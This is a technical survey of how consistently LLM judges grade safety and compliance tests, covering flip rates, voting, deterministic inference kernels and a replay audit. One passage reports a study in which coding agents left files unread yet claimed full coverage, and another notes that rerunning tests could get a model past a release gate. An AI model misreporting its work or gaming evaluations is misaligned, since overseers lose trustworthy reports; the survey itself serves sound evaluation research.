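| Sunkavalli | 11 judges, 125 essays, 3 calls each | Share of the variance at temperature 0.7 that came from sampling | 38% to 100%, with one judge fully deterministic at zero |

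## Repeated calls to hosted judges: pass/fail and rubric grading

A small difference in the computation either leaves a pass/fail verdict unchanged or reverses it, and a reversal may decide whether a company releases a model.

### A safety tool that left the temperature unset

Tamba tested aisev, an open-source tool from the Japan AI Safety Institute that uses a judge model to mark safety tests as passed or failed. The institute released it in September 2025 to apply its guides on safety evaluation and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave (AISI Japan, 2026).

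Tamba found that the tool called its judge without setting a temperature or a seed. The provider then applied its default temperature of 1.0, so the verdicts came from ordinary random sampling. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on one item near the decision boundary reached about 50%. That would mean a 10–10 split if the figure is the share of runs that gave the less common verdict, or roughly 12–8 if it is the share of pairs of runs that disagreed.

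Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips but did not end them. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. One or two of seven borderline items still got different verdicts on different calls, even with a setting called top_k at 1, which leaves only the highest-ranked token to draw from. If the providers applied that setting, random sampling could not have caused the differences. The ranking of the tokens must have changed somewhere in the reply, though calls from outside cannot show why.

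These seven items were borderline cases, so the rate of one or two in seven (14% to 29%) can't be generalized to all safety tests. If one transcript in twenty were as borderline as these and the rest got the same verdict every time, only 0.7% to 1.4% of all transcripts would get inconsistent verdicts. Seven items are also too few to give a reliable rate for borderline cases. When two of seven get inconsistent verdicts, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 71%.

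### A judge that returns a probability

With most judges, an auditor has to repeat a call to find out how close the decision was. Jev, a model from TypeSafe, returns that information with every verdict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) describes it as a decision model, which answers a typed question about a text with a probability, in one forward pass, without generating text. It therefore has no written reasoning in which two runs could diverge.

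For a yes/no question, the user counts a criterion as met if Jev's probability of "yes" is at least 0.5. For a multiple-choice question, the user takes the most probable option. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used both forms in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* to grade texts against rubrics, which are lists of criteria. They also sent one set of requests five times to see whether Jev's answers stayed the same. The set included 819 pairs, each with a chemistry answer and one marking criterion. Every reply listed the same version of Jev, so a change of model is unlikely to have caused any differences.

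With yes/no questions, 2.9% of the chemistry pairs changed verdict at least once in the five passes, compared with 3.3% with multiple-choice questions. Every pair that changed had a mean probability of "met" within 0.1 of 0.5. The probabilities changed far more often than the verdicts. Only 35.8% of pairs got exactly the same probability in all five passes with multiple-choice questions, and only 4.2% did with a more stripped-down form of the yes/no question.

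The margin condition predicts this pattern, in which most scores shift slightly and only the closest decisions flip. If Jev computes its probability p from the gap between two logits, that gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0.41 at a probability of 0.6 and 2.94 at 0.95. Every flip would then have occurred where the typical gap was at most about 0.41, or roughly three bfloat16 steps for logits between 16 and 32. Jev may compute or adjust its probabilities differently, which would change the conversion.

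This result follows partly from arithmetic, because a yes/no verdict can change only if the probability crosses 0.5, and the mean must then be near 0.5 unless the probability jumps a long way. The test rules out such jumps. A pair with a probability of 0.95 on four passes and 0.3 on the fifth would have had a mean of 0.82, and no pair that changed verdict had a mean that far from 0.5. An auditor who uses Jev could therefore treat any probability between 0.4 and 0.6 as a warning after a single call, at least on material like these chemistry answers.

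Other tests of decision models found similar rates of changed verdicts on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that 7 of Jev's 350 decisions (2.0%) changed between two rounds of data collection. The number of correct decisions changed by only one, because changes in opposite directions nearly canceled out. Subramanian repeated calls to five hosted decision models on 50 comparisons, without using stored replies, and got the same verdict on 96% to 100% of them.

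Rao and Callison-Burch got identical verdicts and probabilities from Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, on every pair they repeated. But they made the two runs minutes apart, so server conditions may have been similar, and Perplexity warns in its documentation of occasional differences.

Rao and Callison-Burch also repeated a small sample with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that runs only at temperature 1. Its two runs agreed on 71 of 82 pairs, so about 13% of its verdicts changed. This 13% is not directly comparable with Jev's 3% because most of these criteria had three to five levels instead of two, which gave the judge more chances to change its answer.

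### Repeated verdicts on safety and behavior

*Jagged Judges* tests nine judges on tasks closer to compliance grading, such as deciding whether a reply is unsafe, toxic or evasive. Averaged over the study's three mechanical tests, verdicts changed least for Claude 4.6 Opus (2%) and most for Grok-4.1 Reasoning (9%). Only one of those tests repeats identical inputs. If the three tests count equally, the flip rate on identical inputs could be anywhere from 0% to 6% for Claude and from 0% to 27% for Grok. The study gives the rate for each test in a separate breakdown.

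The study also uses five hypothetical items to show how it calculates its rates. The researchers made up the verdicts, so the example's results are not measurements of any judge.

The real items were harder than average, because *Jagged Judges* selects cases on which judges are likely to be uncertain. For one of the six datasets, it also tested 100 unselected items. Under scripted challenges, judges changed their verdicts on these 5.3 to 12.7 percentage points less often than on the selected items, depending on the script. When a second model adapted its arguments to the conversation, the rate was almost the same on unselected items (70.3%) as on selected ones (69.7%). Identical repeats put no pressure on a judge, so flips on them would probably also be rarer on unselected items, though this comparison did not measure them. On the five-point grading scale, the study ignores one-point moves,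 which lowers the measured flip rate.

These challenges also give some evidence on whether flips cluster on borderline items. Ayyagari could identify close calls only from the flips themselves. In *Jagged Judges*, items whose verdicts varied across identical repeats tended to be the ones on which judges backed down when challenged, with an average correlation of 0.42. Disagreement among the nine judges' first verdicts predicted backing down better, at 0.59. Both correlations are moderate, but they suggest that some items are unstable in several ways at once. A judge that is consistent across repeats may still be easy to talk out of a verdict. Claude 4.6 Opus was the steadiest of the nine in the mechanical tests but the fourth most persuadable under sustained pressure.

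Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested judges on ordinary safety checks, such as whether a reply encourages physical harm, reveals personal information or shows that a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards) has succeeded. They began with 37 models, five judge prompts and 534 labeled items. For each item, the judge returned one of two verdicts and an explanation. The temperature was zero except in a preliminary test of output formats.

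Only the best 12 models and three prompts go on to the main reliability test, so its results apply to judges that have already met an accuracy standard. Many of the candidates are open models that anyone can run locally, so an average over all the judges would not describe hosted services alone.

Biskupski and Kleber measure stability over repeated runs with percent agreement and Fleiss' kappa. Percent agreement between pairs of runs is 100% minus the pairwise flip rate. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so it also depends on how common each verdict is. Suppose two runs disagree on 5% of items. If half of all verdicts are "harmful", chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.90. If only 5% are "harmful", chance would produce 90.5% agreement, and kappa falls to 0.47. Biskupski and Kleber balanced their labels, so the same judge could have a much lower kappa in a compliance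 audit where nearly every transcript passes.

Two further studies report repeated grading in passing. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a reply's five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. If the judge gave whole numbers, the 0.07 could mean that about five of the 30 replies each had one score that differed by a point from the other four. The ranking of the replies by average score matched their intended levels of sycophancy equally well at all three temperatures, with a correlation of about 0.88.

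*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes resending prompts from a pilot. Out of 1,152 items per judge, the score changed on 7 for GPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 for Claude Opus 4.5. It changed on none for Gemma 4 26B, the only judge known to run at temperature zero. Dividing the first three counts by 1,152 would not give flip rates, because the researchers did not have to repeat every item, they changed the form of the call for most of the prompts they repeated, and the service they used does not reveal its temperature.

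None of these studies measures how often verdicts flip when judges grade against an AI company's published behavior specification. Flips could be more common there than with a chemistry marking scheme, because specifications contain general rules that leave room for interpretation. Three judges grading the same replies against OpenAI's Model Spec often disagreed, and in *Jagged Judges* disagreement among judges was associated with unstable verdicts. But judges can also disagree with one another while each gives the same verdict every time.

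### From flips to a compliance rate

An auditor often reports one number, the share of transcripts that comply. If flips on different transcripts are independent, this share has the same run-to-run standard deviation as a win rate,

√(F / 2N),

where F is the pairwise flip rate and N is the number of transcripts. The 2 is there because two independent calls on a transcript that fails with probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. With F = 5% and N = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points.

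The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so about one pair of runs in twenty will differ by more than 1.4 points on identical transcripts. If an auditor compares two versions of a model, a difference of half a point is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The spread is larger for smaller groups. If the auditor divides 1,000 transcripts equally among 100 rules, each rule has ten transcripts, and the standard deviation for a single rule is 5 points.

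The five passes with Jev provide a rough test of the formula. If a pair's verdict changes over five passes, the verdicts split either 4–1 or 3–2, and any two of them, compared at random, disagree 40% or 60% of the time. If 2.9% of the chemistry pairs changed, F was between 1.2% and 1.7%. For 819 pairs, the formula then gives a standard deviation of 0.27 to 0.33 points. Rao and Callison-Burch measured 0.36 points for accuracy, which varies in the same way as a compliance rate. This is a good match, given that five passes provide only an approximate estimate of the spread.

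The usual standard error for a sample already includes the effect of these flips if the auditor grades each transcript once. At a compliance rate of 90%, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts has a standard error of 0.95 points. With a flip rate of 5%, the judge contributes 0.5 points and the choice of transcripts 0.81, which combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Repeating the calls reduces only the judge's part, while grading more transcripts reduces both.

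Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked coding agents to review sets of files and used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify their reports. The agents left some files unread in 774 reviews. In 80.4% of those reviews, the judge classified the report as misleading because it either claimed full coverage or did not mention the unread files. If two calls to the judge disagreed on 5% of these reports, the 80.4% figure would have a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. For a single model with about 60 such reviews, the standard deviation would be 2 points.

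The 5% flip rate is an assumption, but it helps identify which findings could change if the reports were judged again. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% to 96% across the models, a much wider spread than flips at that rate could produce. But Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B differed by only about 0.2 percentage points, and a second round of judging could easily have reversed their order.

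### When one failure blocks a release

Averages hide flips that a strict rule exposes. Suppose a company releases a model only if it passes every safety test, and the judge fails three of the items in 20% of calls and passes all the others every time. The chance that at least one of the three fails is

1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%,

so the company would block the same model about half the time. On a test set of 1,000 items, these three would make up less than 0.1 points of the pairwise flip rate. The items need not be very unstable, either. If 100 items each fail in 1% of calls, the rule blocks the model 63% of the time.

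A company could also get past the rule by repeating the test. In the three-item example, the model has a 76% chance of passing at least once in two attempts and an 88% chance in three. A rule that counts any single failure therefore also needs a rule for reruns, set before anyone sees the results.

A minimum compliance rate is less sensitive to individual items, but models close to the threshold have the same problem. If a model's compliance rate averages 95.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, it will fall below a 95% threshold in about 16% of runs.

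### What majority voting fixes

An auditor can call the judge several times on each item and keep the most common verdict. The table shows the effect on an item that fails in 20% of calls and one that fails in 45%, assuming the calls are independent.

| Calls per item | Item failing 20% of calls ends as a fail | Three such items block release | Item failing 45% of calls ends as a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
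| 1 | 20% | 49% | 45% |
| 3 | 10% | 28% | 43% |
| 5 | 6% | 16% | 41% |
| 11 | 1% | 3% | 37% |

Voting works well when the judge clearly leans one way, but it helps least on the items with the closest splits, where it is most needed. Yagubyan found the same pattern in comparisons at temperature 1. A single call matched the majority of 50 calls 86.6% of the time, and about three calls were enough to reach 90%. But when at least 10% of the calls on a pair gave the minority verdict, it took 15 calls to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%. Steadier pairs took one call to reach 90% and three to reach 95%.

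Using the same number of calls for every item would therefore be wasteful. An auditor could call the judge three times on each transcript, add calls where the three verdicts differ, and send any transcripts that remain close to an even split to a person. Three calls will miss some unstable items, since an item that fails 20% of the time gets three identical verdicts in 52% of cases.

Voting makes a verdict more repeatable, but it does not correct a judge that misapplies the rule. In the refund case, the judge returned "non-compliant" in seven calls out of ten. If the shop's owner meant the rule to cover only explicit promises, the right answer is "compliant". If the judge's true rate of "non-compliant" verdicts is 70%, a single call would then be wrong 70% of the time, and a majority vote over 11 calls would be wrong 92% of the time.

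Using several different judges may not remove such errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's most confident wrong verdicts. On rubrics with several levels, three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. They also tested juries, which combine several judges' verdicts, and found none significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

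A vote can also change the compliance rate. If ten items each fail in 20% of calls, an auditor who calls the judge once per item will count two failures on average. With 11 calls per item and a majority vote, the average falls to about 0.1 failures. A rate based on votes is therefore not directly comparable with one based on single calls. The final verdict also does not show whether the vote was 11–0 or 6–5. Tamba recommends reporting disagreement in the judge's verdicts next to the safety scores, and an auditor who keeps every vote can do this without making more calls.

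### When repeated calls are not independent

Both the formula and the table assume independence. If any two calls on the same item have a correlation of r, then k calls reduce the variance of their average only as much as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent calls would. With r = 0.3, ten calls are worth about 2.7 independent ones. With r = 1 they are worth one, and an 11–0 vote shows no more than a single verdict.

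Stored replies can produce a correlation of 1, and the auditor's own software may be what stores them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* sends a recurring prompt once in its main runs and reuses the reply. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main run, 12 of Luna's verdicts came from replies their software had stored during an earlier test. They had bypassed the store for the second run of that test because the two runs would otherwise have matched automatically. An auditor who wants to measure flips has to switch off such a store and then check whether the provider keeps one too.

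Calls can be correlated even when the model computes each reply afresh. Ten requests sent at the same moment may share a batch, or at least be processed under similar traffic, and so go through the same arithmetic. Their verdicts would then agree with each other more than with the verdict from a call made the next day. Spreading the calls over several hours would cover more of the conditions that affect the judge, but spreading them over days increases the risk that the provider will change the model between calls.

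Flips on different items can also be correlated, which matters more for the compliance rate than for any single verdict. Rounding is unlikely to cause much of this correlation, because there is no obvious reason it would push many unrelated items toward "fail" on the same run. A new model version or a faulty server could do so by making the judge stricter on everything it grades. Even a small correlation matters when there are many items. With 1,000 transcripts, an average correlation of 0.01 between flips multiplies the variance of the compliance rate by about 11, which raises the standard deviation from 0.5 points to 1.7.

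## Engineering tests: making inference repeatable

A majority vote works around an unstable judge without changing it. Operators of the inference software can also make it add numbers in the same order for a given request, no matter how busy the server is. Several groups have built software that does this and measured how much it slows a model down.

### One order of addition for every batch

*CoRun* illustrates the idea with a kernel that adds a row of four numbers. Suppose the numbers are 256, 1, 1 and 1, and the kernel rounds every intermediate result to bfloat16. If the row is alone in the batch, the kernel may split it between two cores, which gives (256 + 1) + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258. If the batch has four rows, there are enough whole rows to keep both cores busy, so one core adds this row from left to right and gets 256. A batch-invariant kernel uses the same order for every batch.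 Since the exact sum is 259, either order gives a wrong answer, and fixing the order makes the error repeatable without removing it.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote three operations in this way. Normalization was the easiest. One core computes the whole sum for a token, even when the batch is so small that other cores sit unused. The lab considers this acceptable because small batches finish quickly.

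For matrix multiplication, the lab compiles one kernel with a single tile size and a single hardware instruction, and uses it for every batch without splitting any sum between cores. In the lab's test, this kernel was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library, and the gap was wider with very small batches. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a larger gap with matrices from Llama-3.1-8B, where the lab's kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second and NVIDIA's at 527. This is partly because the lab's kernel does not use some features of recent GPUs.

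Attention is harder to make repeatable because its sums run over the text, which grows with every token and can reach the kernel split in different ways. When the model processes the 1,000th token, the other 999 may already be in storage, or the server may be processing them in the same pass. The order of addition has to be the same in both cases. Some kernels add up the stored tokens and the new ones separately, so with blocks of 32, 80 stored tokens need three blocks and 48 new ones need two, making five instead of four. The lab solves this by writing the new tokens' results into storage first. The kernel then reads all 128 tokens together in the same four blocks, regardless of which tokens are new.

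Kernels divide long texts among several cores to keep the GPU busy. An ordinary kernel chooses the number of pieces to suit the batch, so the same text can be split differently in different batches. The lab fixes the size of each piece instead. With pieces of 256 tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens always divides into three full pieces and one of 232, and several cores can still share the work.

With these kernels, the lab's Feynman test produced one text instead of 80 different ones. In a separate speed test, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens on one GPU. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. The lab had made little effort to optimize the kernels.

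### The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang

Both of these widely used engines now have a mode based on the lab's work. In vLLM, the user turns it on with one setting before starting the server. The project's guide to the mode, *Batch Invariance*, still described it as a beta in November 2026. The guide lists support for NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onward, AMD's Instinct GPUs and some Intel processors. An earlier version required an H100 or newer.

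The developers have tested batch-invariant mode on many open models, from Qwen3-0.6B to DeepSeek-V3.1, including several mixture-of-experts models. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, the judge that *Cherry-pick Override* compared on two hosted services, so an auditor with suitable GPUs could run that judge in this mode. Only the provider could turn on such a mode for a closed model such as Claude or GPT.

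The mode turns off some faster methods of combining results from several GPUs, and on some GPUs it also runs without a compiler that normally speeds up the model. In August 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, the developers' task list, still listed prefix caching (the reuse of stored prompt results), a 4-bit number format and speculative decoding as "nice to have", with a note that speculative decoding "might be hard". AMD support was on the same list and has since been added, so the others may follow.

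SGLang's deterministic mode also takes one setting to turn on. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the mode works when the server splits long prompts into pieces, and it allows prefix caching with most attention kernels. Among the common kernels, only FlashInfer doesn't allow prefix caching in this mode, and SGLang may choose FlashInfer by default on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Without prefix caching, the server has to process the judge's instructions again for every transcript.

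Turning on a batch-invariant mode does not guarantee that it works on a particular machine. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried the first version of vLLM's mode on several small models, and every model's output still depended on the batch. They did not test Qwen3-8B, the model for which the developers had claimed success. monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, describes a later vLLM test that compares greedy output with and without speculative decoding. The two texts should match when batch invariance is on, but the test failed intermittently on L4 GPUs while passing on other hardware. SGLang provides a test that users can run themselves. It sends repeated prompts and should report exactly one distinct output for each.

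### How much the modes slow a model down

Neither guide gives a figure for the slowdown, but several groups have measured it. Some report running time and others throughput (tokens per second), so the table converts all results to running time relative to the engine's ordinary mode.

| Source | Engine and model | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Early vLLM version, Qwen3-8B | 1.6 to 2.1 |
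| LMSYS | SGLang, average | 1.3 |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Qi and colleagues | vLLM, Qwen3-8B and 14B, batches of four | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| *CoRun* | vLLM 0.25.0, three very large models | up to 3.8 |

The tests used different GPUs, models and batch sizes, so the table does not establish that SGLang's mode has less overhead than vLLM's. Many audits could tolerate even the worst case, in which a run that normally takes an hour would take just under four. That is only a little more computing time than calling an ordinary judge three times per transcript for a majority vote.

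A company that serves many customers can lose more speed. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang, which produced 931 tokens per second in ordinary mode. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to 415. Waiting times can grow faster than computing times, because requests pile up on a slower server. With 18 new requests per second, the median reply took 10.6 seconds in deterministic mode and 2.84 in ordinary mode.

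### Different numbers of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels keep the order of addition constant on one GPU. When several GPUs share a sum, the grouping also depends on the number of GPUs. With eight numbers, a single GPU might add from left to right, while two GPUs might add four each and then combine the two subtotals.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, name LLM judges among the uses that need repeatable output. Their solution is to add in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, as in a knockout tournament:

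((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h)).

One GPU can do all of this, two can take half each, and four can take one pair each, without changing the grouping.

To test the method, they ran Qwen3-8B on a set of competition mathematics problems with 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs and three batch sizes, 12 configurations in all. They sampled tokens at random with a fixed seed. With ordinary kernels, every problem produced 12 different texts. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.87 different texts per problem, and adding the tree method reduced it to exactly 1.

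With the batch-invariant kernels, all three batch sizes gave the same text on one GPU. They also gave the same text as each other on two GPUs, but it differed from the one-GPU text. On four and eight GPUs, the batch size still mattered. That makes at most 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 texts, which explains the 7.87. Two GPUs produce only two subtotals, and adding them in either order gives the same result. Four or more GPUs produce subtotals that can be grouped in several ways, and *CoRun* notes that a common method of combining them uses different orders for different positions in the batch. This may be why batch invariance failed there. vLLM's current mode also keeps this order constant, except for certain unusual model sizes.

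On four GPUs, batch invariance and the tree method together increased running time by 22% to 63%. An auditor who always uses the same machine gains little from the tree method, but it is more useful when a second auditor wants to check the verdicts with fewer GPUs of the same type. Zhang and colleagues tested two types of GPU separately, so their results do not show that different types agree.

### Cheaper schemes

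A server can also keep the ordinary fast kernels and fix the size of the batches they receive. Most of these kernels give a request the same result at any position in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. *CoRun* therefore processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to 256 places with dummy tokens during generation. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The padding wastes computation when few requests are active, and with a single active request and more than 64 places, *CoRun* was slower than the batch-invariant mode.

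Qi and colleagues fix the batch size and the padded length of each request. In vLLM, this stopped replies from depending on the contents or lengths of other requests, and added only 5.4% to 6.9% to the average running time. The guarantee holds only while the batch size stays the same, and they did not test mixture-of-experts models.

Gond and colleagues have the server generate text quickly and check it afterwards. The server processes the prompt in a repeatable way, then generates a few dozen tokens with its ordinary kernels, in whatever batch is running. It then recomputes those tokens in a single pass of fixed size, which always adds numbers in the same order. If the two versions agree, the server sends the tokens to the user. If the fast version of the refund verdict contains "amounts" where the check produces "stops", the server keeps "stops", deletes everything after it and continues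 from there. It also replaces the fast version's stored results with those from the check, so that rounding differences don't carry over into later tokens.

The scheme is efficient because most tokens pass the check. When every request needed a deterministic reply, the server had to recompute between 0% and 11% of tokens, depending on the set of prompts. Only requests that require determinism incur this extra work. In the test with 11 requests, one of them deterministic, throughput was 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 in SGLang's own deterministic mode. Gond and colleagues mention safety audits as a case where a user would want determinism despite the extra work.

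According to *CoRun*'s summary, Chu and colleagues' system, MarginGate, runs the check only when the margin is small enough for rounding to change the token. This might miss some divergences, because Chu and colleagues found that not all of one reasoning model's divergences were near-ties.

### Higher precision

An engine can compute in FP32 instead of fixing the order of addition. The order then matters less, because exact ties nearly disappear and most rounding errors are far smaller than the margin. Yuan and colleagues estimate that FP32 takes about twice the memory and running time of bfloat16.

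Their method, LayerCast, needs less memory than full FP32. It stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before the layer needs them. It still does all the arithmetic in FP32, which is slower than bfloat16 arithmetic. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the stored weights take about 14 GB instead of 28 GB. Yuan and colleagues report that LayerCast makes output about as repeatable as full FP32 does, with 34% less memory in total.

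FP32 makes flips rarer but does not guarantee identical bits, and some texts in Yuan and colleagues' experiment still diverged. The experiment also varied the type and number of GPUs, which batch-invariant kernels do not cover. Batch invariance is therefore the better choice for an auditor who controls the machine, while FP32 may help more when different people repeat an audit on different hardware. The two methods also combine well. Zhang and colleagues' tree kernel for matrix multiplication reached only 63% of the speed of NVIDIA's kernel in bfloat16, but roughly matched it in FP32.

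### What a local judge must hold fixed

An auditor who downloads a judge's weights doesn't have to worry about the provider replacing the model, but other things also affect the verdict.

| What to hold fixed | How a change could alter a verdict |
|---|---|
| Weights | A revised or compressed copy produces different logits |
| Tokenizer | The same transcript reaches the model as different tokens |
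| Prompt template | An extra space, a new default instruction or today's date changes the input |
| Engine version and settings | Releases may differ in how they process logits, form batches or reuse stored results |
| Kernels and drivers | A different attention kernel may add in another order |
| GPU type and count | Both can change how the machine groups its sums |
| Number format | Values round at different points |

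Changes in the first three rows alter the model or its input, so no kernel can compensate for them. The other four mostly affect rounding. *CoRun* and Qi and colleagues limit their guarantees to a fixed set of hardware, software and number formats. An auditor can record a checksum of the model files, save the exact tokens sent to the judge, and keep a copy of the whole software environment.

Even with everything in the table fixed, an ordinary engine can give different verdicts because the auditor's own requests share batches. Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 transcripts at once. The engine starts new ones as others finish, and small differences in timing can put the refund transcript in a batch of 40 on one run and 37 on the next. Adding one transcript to the test set could have the same effect. Kadadekar's rerun of unstable refusal labels showed this kind of effect on a vLLM server with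 standard kernels.

#### Sending one request at a time

The simplest remedy is to wait for each verdict before sending the next transcript, so that every request has a batch to itself. Qi and colleagues tested this with a small Gemma model on two GPUs, and all repeated runs agreed when the request was alone. When the request shared ordinary batches of two, four and eight with requests that changed from run to run, agreement fell to 72.4%, 43.6% and 21.8%.

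SGLang's FAQ recommends sending one request at a time with prefix caching off, but describes the results only as "mostly deterministic". The caution is reasonable, since Qi et al. and Pape et al. both saw some results vary at a batch size of one.

Processing requests one at a time is slow but often practical. In Gond and colleagues' test, a batch of ten requests produced 845 tokens per second, or about 85 per request. If a lone request ran at that same 85 tokens per second, 1,000 explanations of 300 tokens each would take about an hour, compared with six minutes in batches of ten. An hour is acceptable for an audit of this size, but an audit of 100,000 transcripts would probably take too long.

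Whichever method the auditor chooses, comparing logits is a more sensitive test of it than comparing verdicts. With ordinary batching, Qi and colleagues found that the text matched in 52.59% of pairs of runs, but the 20 highest logits matched throughout in only 35.93%. In about one pair in six, the logits differed even though the text was identical. A test that compared only verdicts would pass even more pairs with different logits, and the same differences could later flip the verdict on a transcript that was a closer call.

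### Repeatable verdicts and correct ones

Joshi and colleagues object to deterministic inference altogether. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, published in January 2026 partly as a reply to Thinking Machines Lab, they argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over possible replies, and that an evaluation based on only one reply conceals the others. In their experiments, testing with a single deterministic reply underestimated safety risks because some dangerous behavior appeared only when they drew many samples.

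The objection is strongest for the model under test. If the shop's assistant promises a refund in one conversation out of fifty, the owner needs to know, and a single greedy reply will probably not reveal it. That is a reason to draw more than one sample, which batch-invariant kernels allow. SGLang's deterministic mode also works at temperatures above zero, where replies vary by seed but the same seed always gives the same reply. An auditor could grade replies from fifty seeds and publish the seeds so that someone else could reproduce every reply.

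Rounding flips are also a poor measure of a judge's uncertainty. They depend on traffic as well as on the transcript, so a judge that is almost evenly split between two verdicts might return the same one repeatedly when traffic is light. Sampling the judge deliberately, with recorded seeds, gives a better estimate. Repeatability also makes other experiments easier to interpret. If the auditor rewords the judge's template and a verdict changes, the new wording must be the cause, because the old prompt would have produced the old verdict again.

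Joshi and colleagues are still right that determinism can hide useful information. In the refund case, the judge's split verdicts were a warning that the case was close. With batch-invariant kernels, all ten calls would give the same verdict, and which one might depend only on the order of addition a programmer chose. If that verdict misapplies the owner's rule, the judge would be wrong every time. An auditor who used split votes to choose transcripts for human review would no longer send this one. To find close cases, the auditor would need to sample with several seeds or look for small margins in the judge's reasoning. A new version of the engine may also add in a different order, which could give the same transcript the opposite verdict on every call.

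## A preregistered audit of shared and self-hosted judges

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) repeatedly sent the same hundred judge requests, first to one hosted model, then to four, and finally to a model on a self-hosted server. They preregistered their main tests, writing down the measures, the pass marks and the rules for handling bad replies before they collected the data. Preregistration matters here because the same replies give an agreement figure of 78%, 95% or 99%, depending on how one counts.

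### What the judge had to do

The audit began as a study of whether a model can predict from a half-finished solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer will be right. Zhu and Zhang first required the judge to pass repeatability tests. It failed in two campaigns, and they never reached the original question.

In the first campaign, the judge answered A or B to say whether a solution would turn out correct. The software used the probability of each letter to rank four solutions to the same problem. The judge favored certain letters regardless of their meaning. When the researchers swapped the meanings of A and B, the ranking tended to reverse, with a median rank correlation of −0.63 (1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order).

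Zhu and Zhang then asked every question both ways and averaged the results. The probabilities now changed by a median of only 0.0067 between repeats, within the limit of 0.03, but the median rank correlation was 0.40, below the pass mark of 0.90. Most of the solutions were too close to rank. In a typical group, the two closest differed by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ in probability, so a tiny perturbation could swap them. Only 16% of the problems had both correct and incorrect solutions, which they acknowledge as a fault in their design. They also simulated drawing up to 500 samples per question, and none of the 500 simulated runs at any sample size passed.

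The second campaign used a judge that ranks ten solutions in a single reply. It was a date-stamped version of Qwen3.7-Plus, run on a shared endpoint at temperature zero with reasoning switched off. The original plan for the replay test accepted either small changes in probabilities or an exact match. This judge returned no probabilities, so only the exact match applied. A replay counted as identical only if all ten solutions came back in the same order, and 99 of 100 replays had to be identical.

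### One replay, three agreement figures

At least 24 hours after the first calls, Zhu and Zhang sent the 100 requests again. All 100 replies arrived in the right format, and the service reported the same model name throughout. The full ranking was identical in 78 of them. A standard 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 69% to 85%, far below the required 99%. (The study also advertises 52,988 request attempts, but that figure counts every attempt in the two campaigns. This result rests on 100 pairs of calls.)

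The judge put the same solution first in 95 of the 100 replays. Ten solutions form 45 pairs, so 100 rankings contain 4,500, and 4,436 of these (98.6%) kept their order. The three figures differ because each reacts differently to the same change. Suppose the first call ranks ten solutions from A to J:

| Change on the second call | Identical ranking? | Same first place? | Pairs in the same order |
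|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | 45 of 45 (100%) |
| E and F swap places | no | yes | 44 of 45 (97.8%) |
| A and B swap places | no | no | 44 of 45 (97.8%) |
| J moves from last to first | no | no | 36 of 45 (80%) |

If E and F swapped places in every replay, the judge would score 0% on exact rankings, 100% on first places and 97.8% on pairs. In the real data, 11 of the 22 changed rankings differed by a single swap of neighbors, and the other 11 changed the order of 2 to 11 pairs each. The changes affected 16 of the 25 underlying problems, so they did not all come from one request. They did cluster in certain rankings, since only about 52% of the rankings would have matched if every pair had had the same independent 1.4% chance of changing.

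None of the audit's figures converts into a flip rate for compliance judges, because the audit included no task in which a judge decides whether one transcript meets a rule. The 78% figure implies a pairwise flip rate of 22%, but that rate is for rankings of ten solutions, which can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, while a compliance verdict has two possible values. If an auditor passed the top five solutions and failed the rest, a swap of neighbors would change a verdict only if it involved fifth and sixth place. The 1.4% for pairs is a little closer to a compliance figure, but it describes the relative order of two solutions within a longer ranking.

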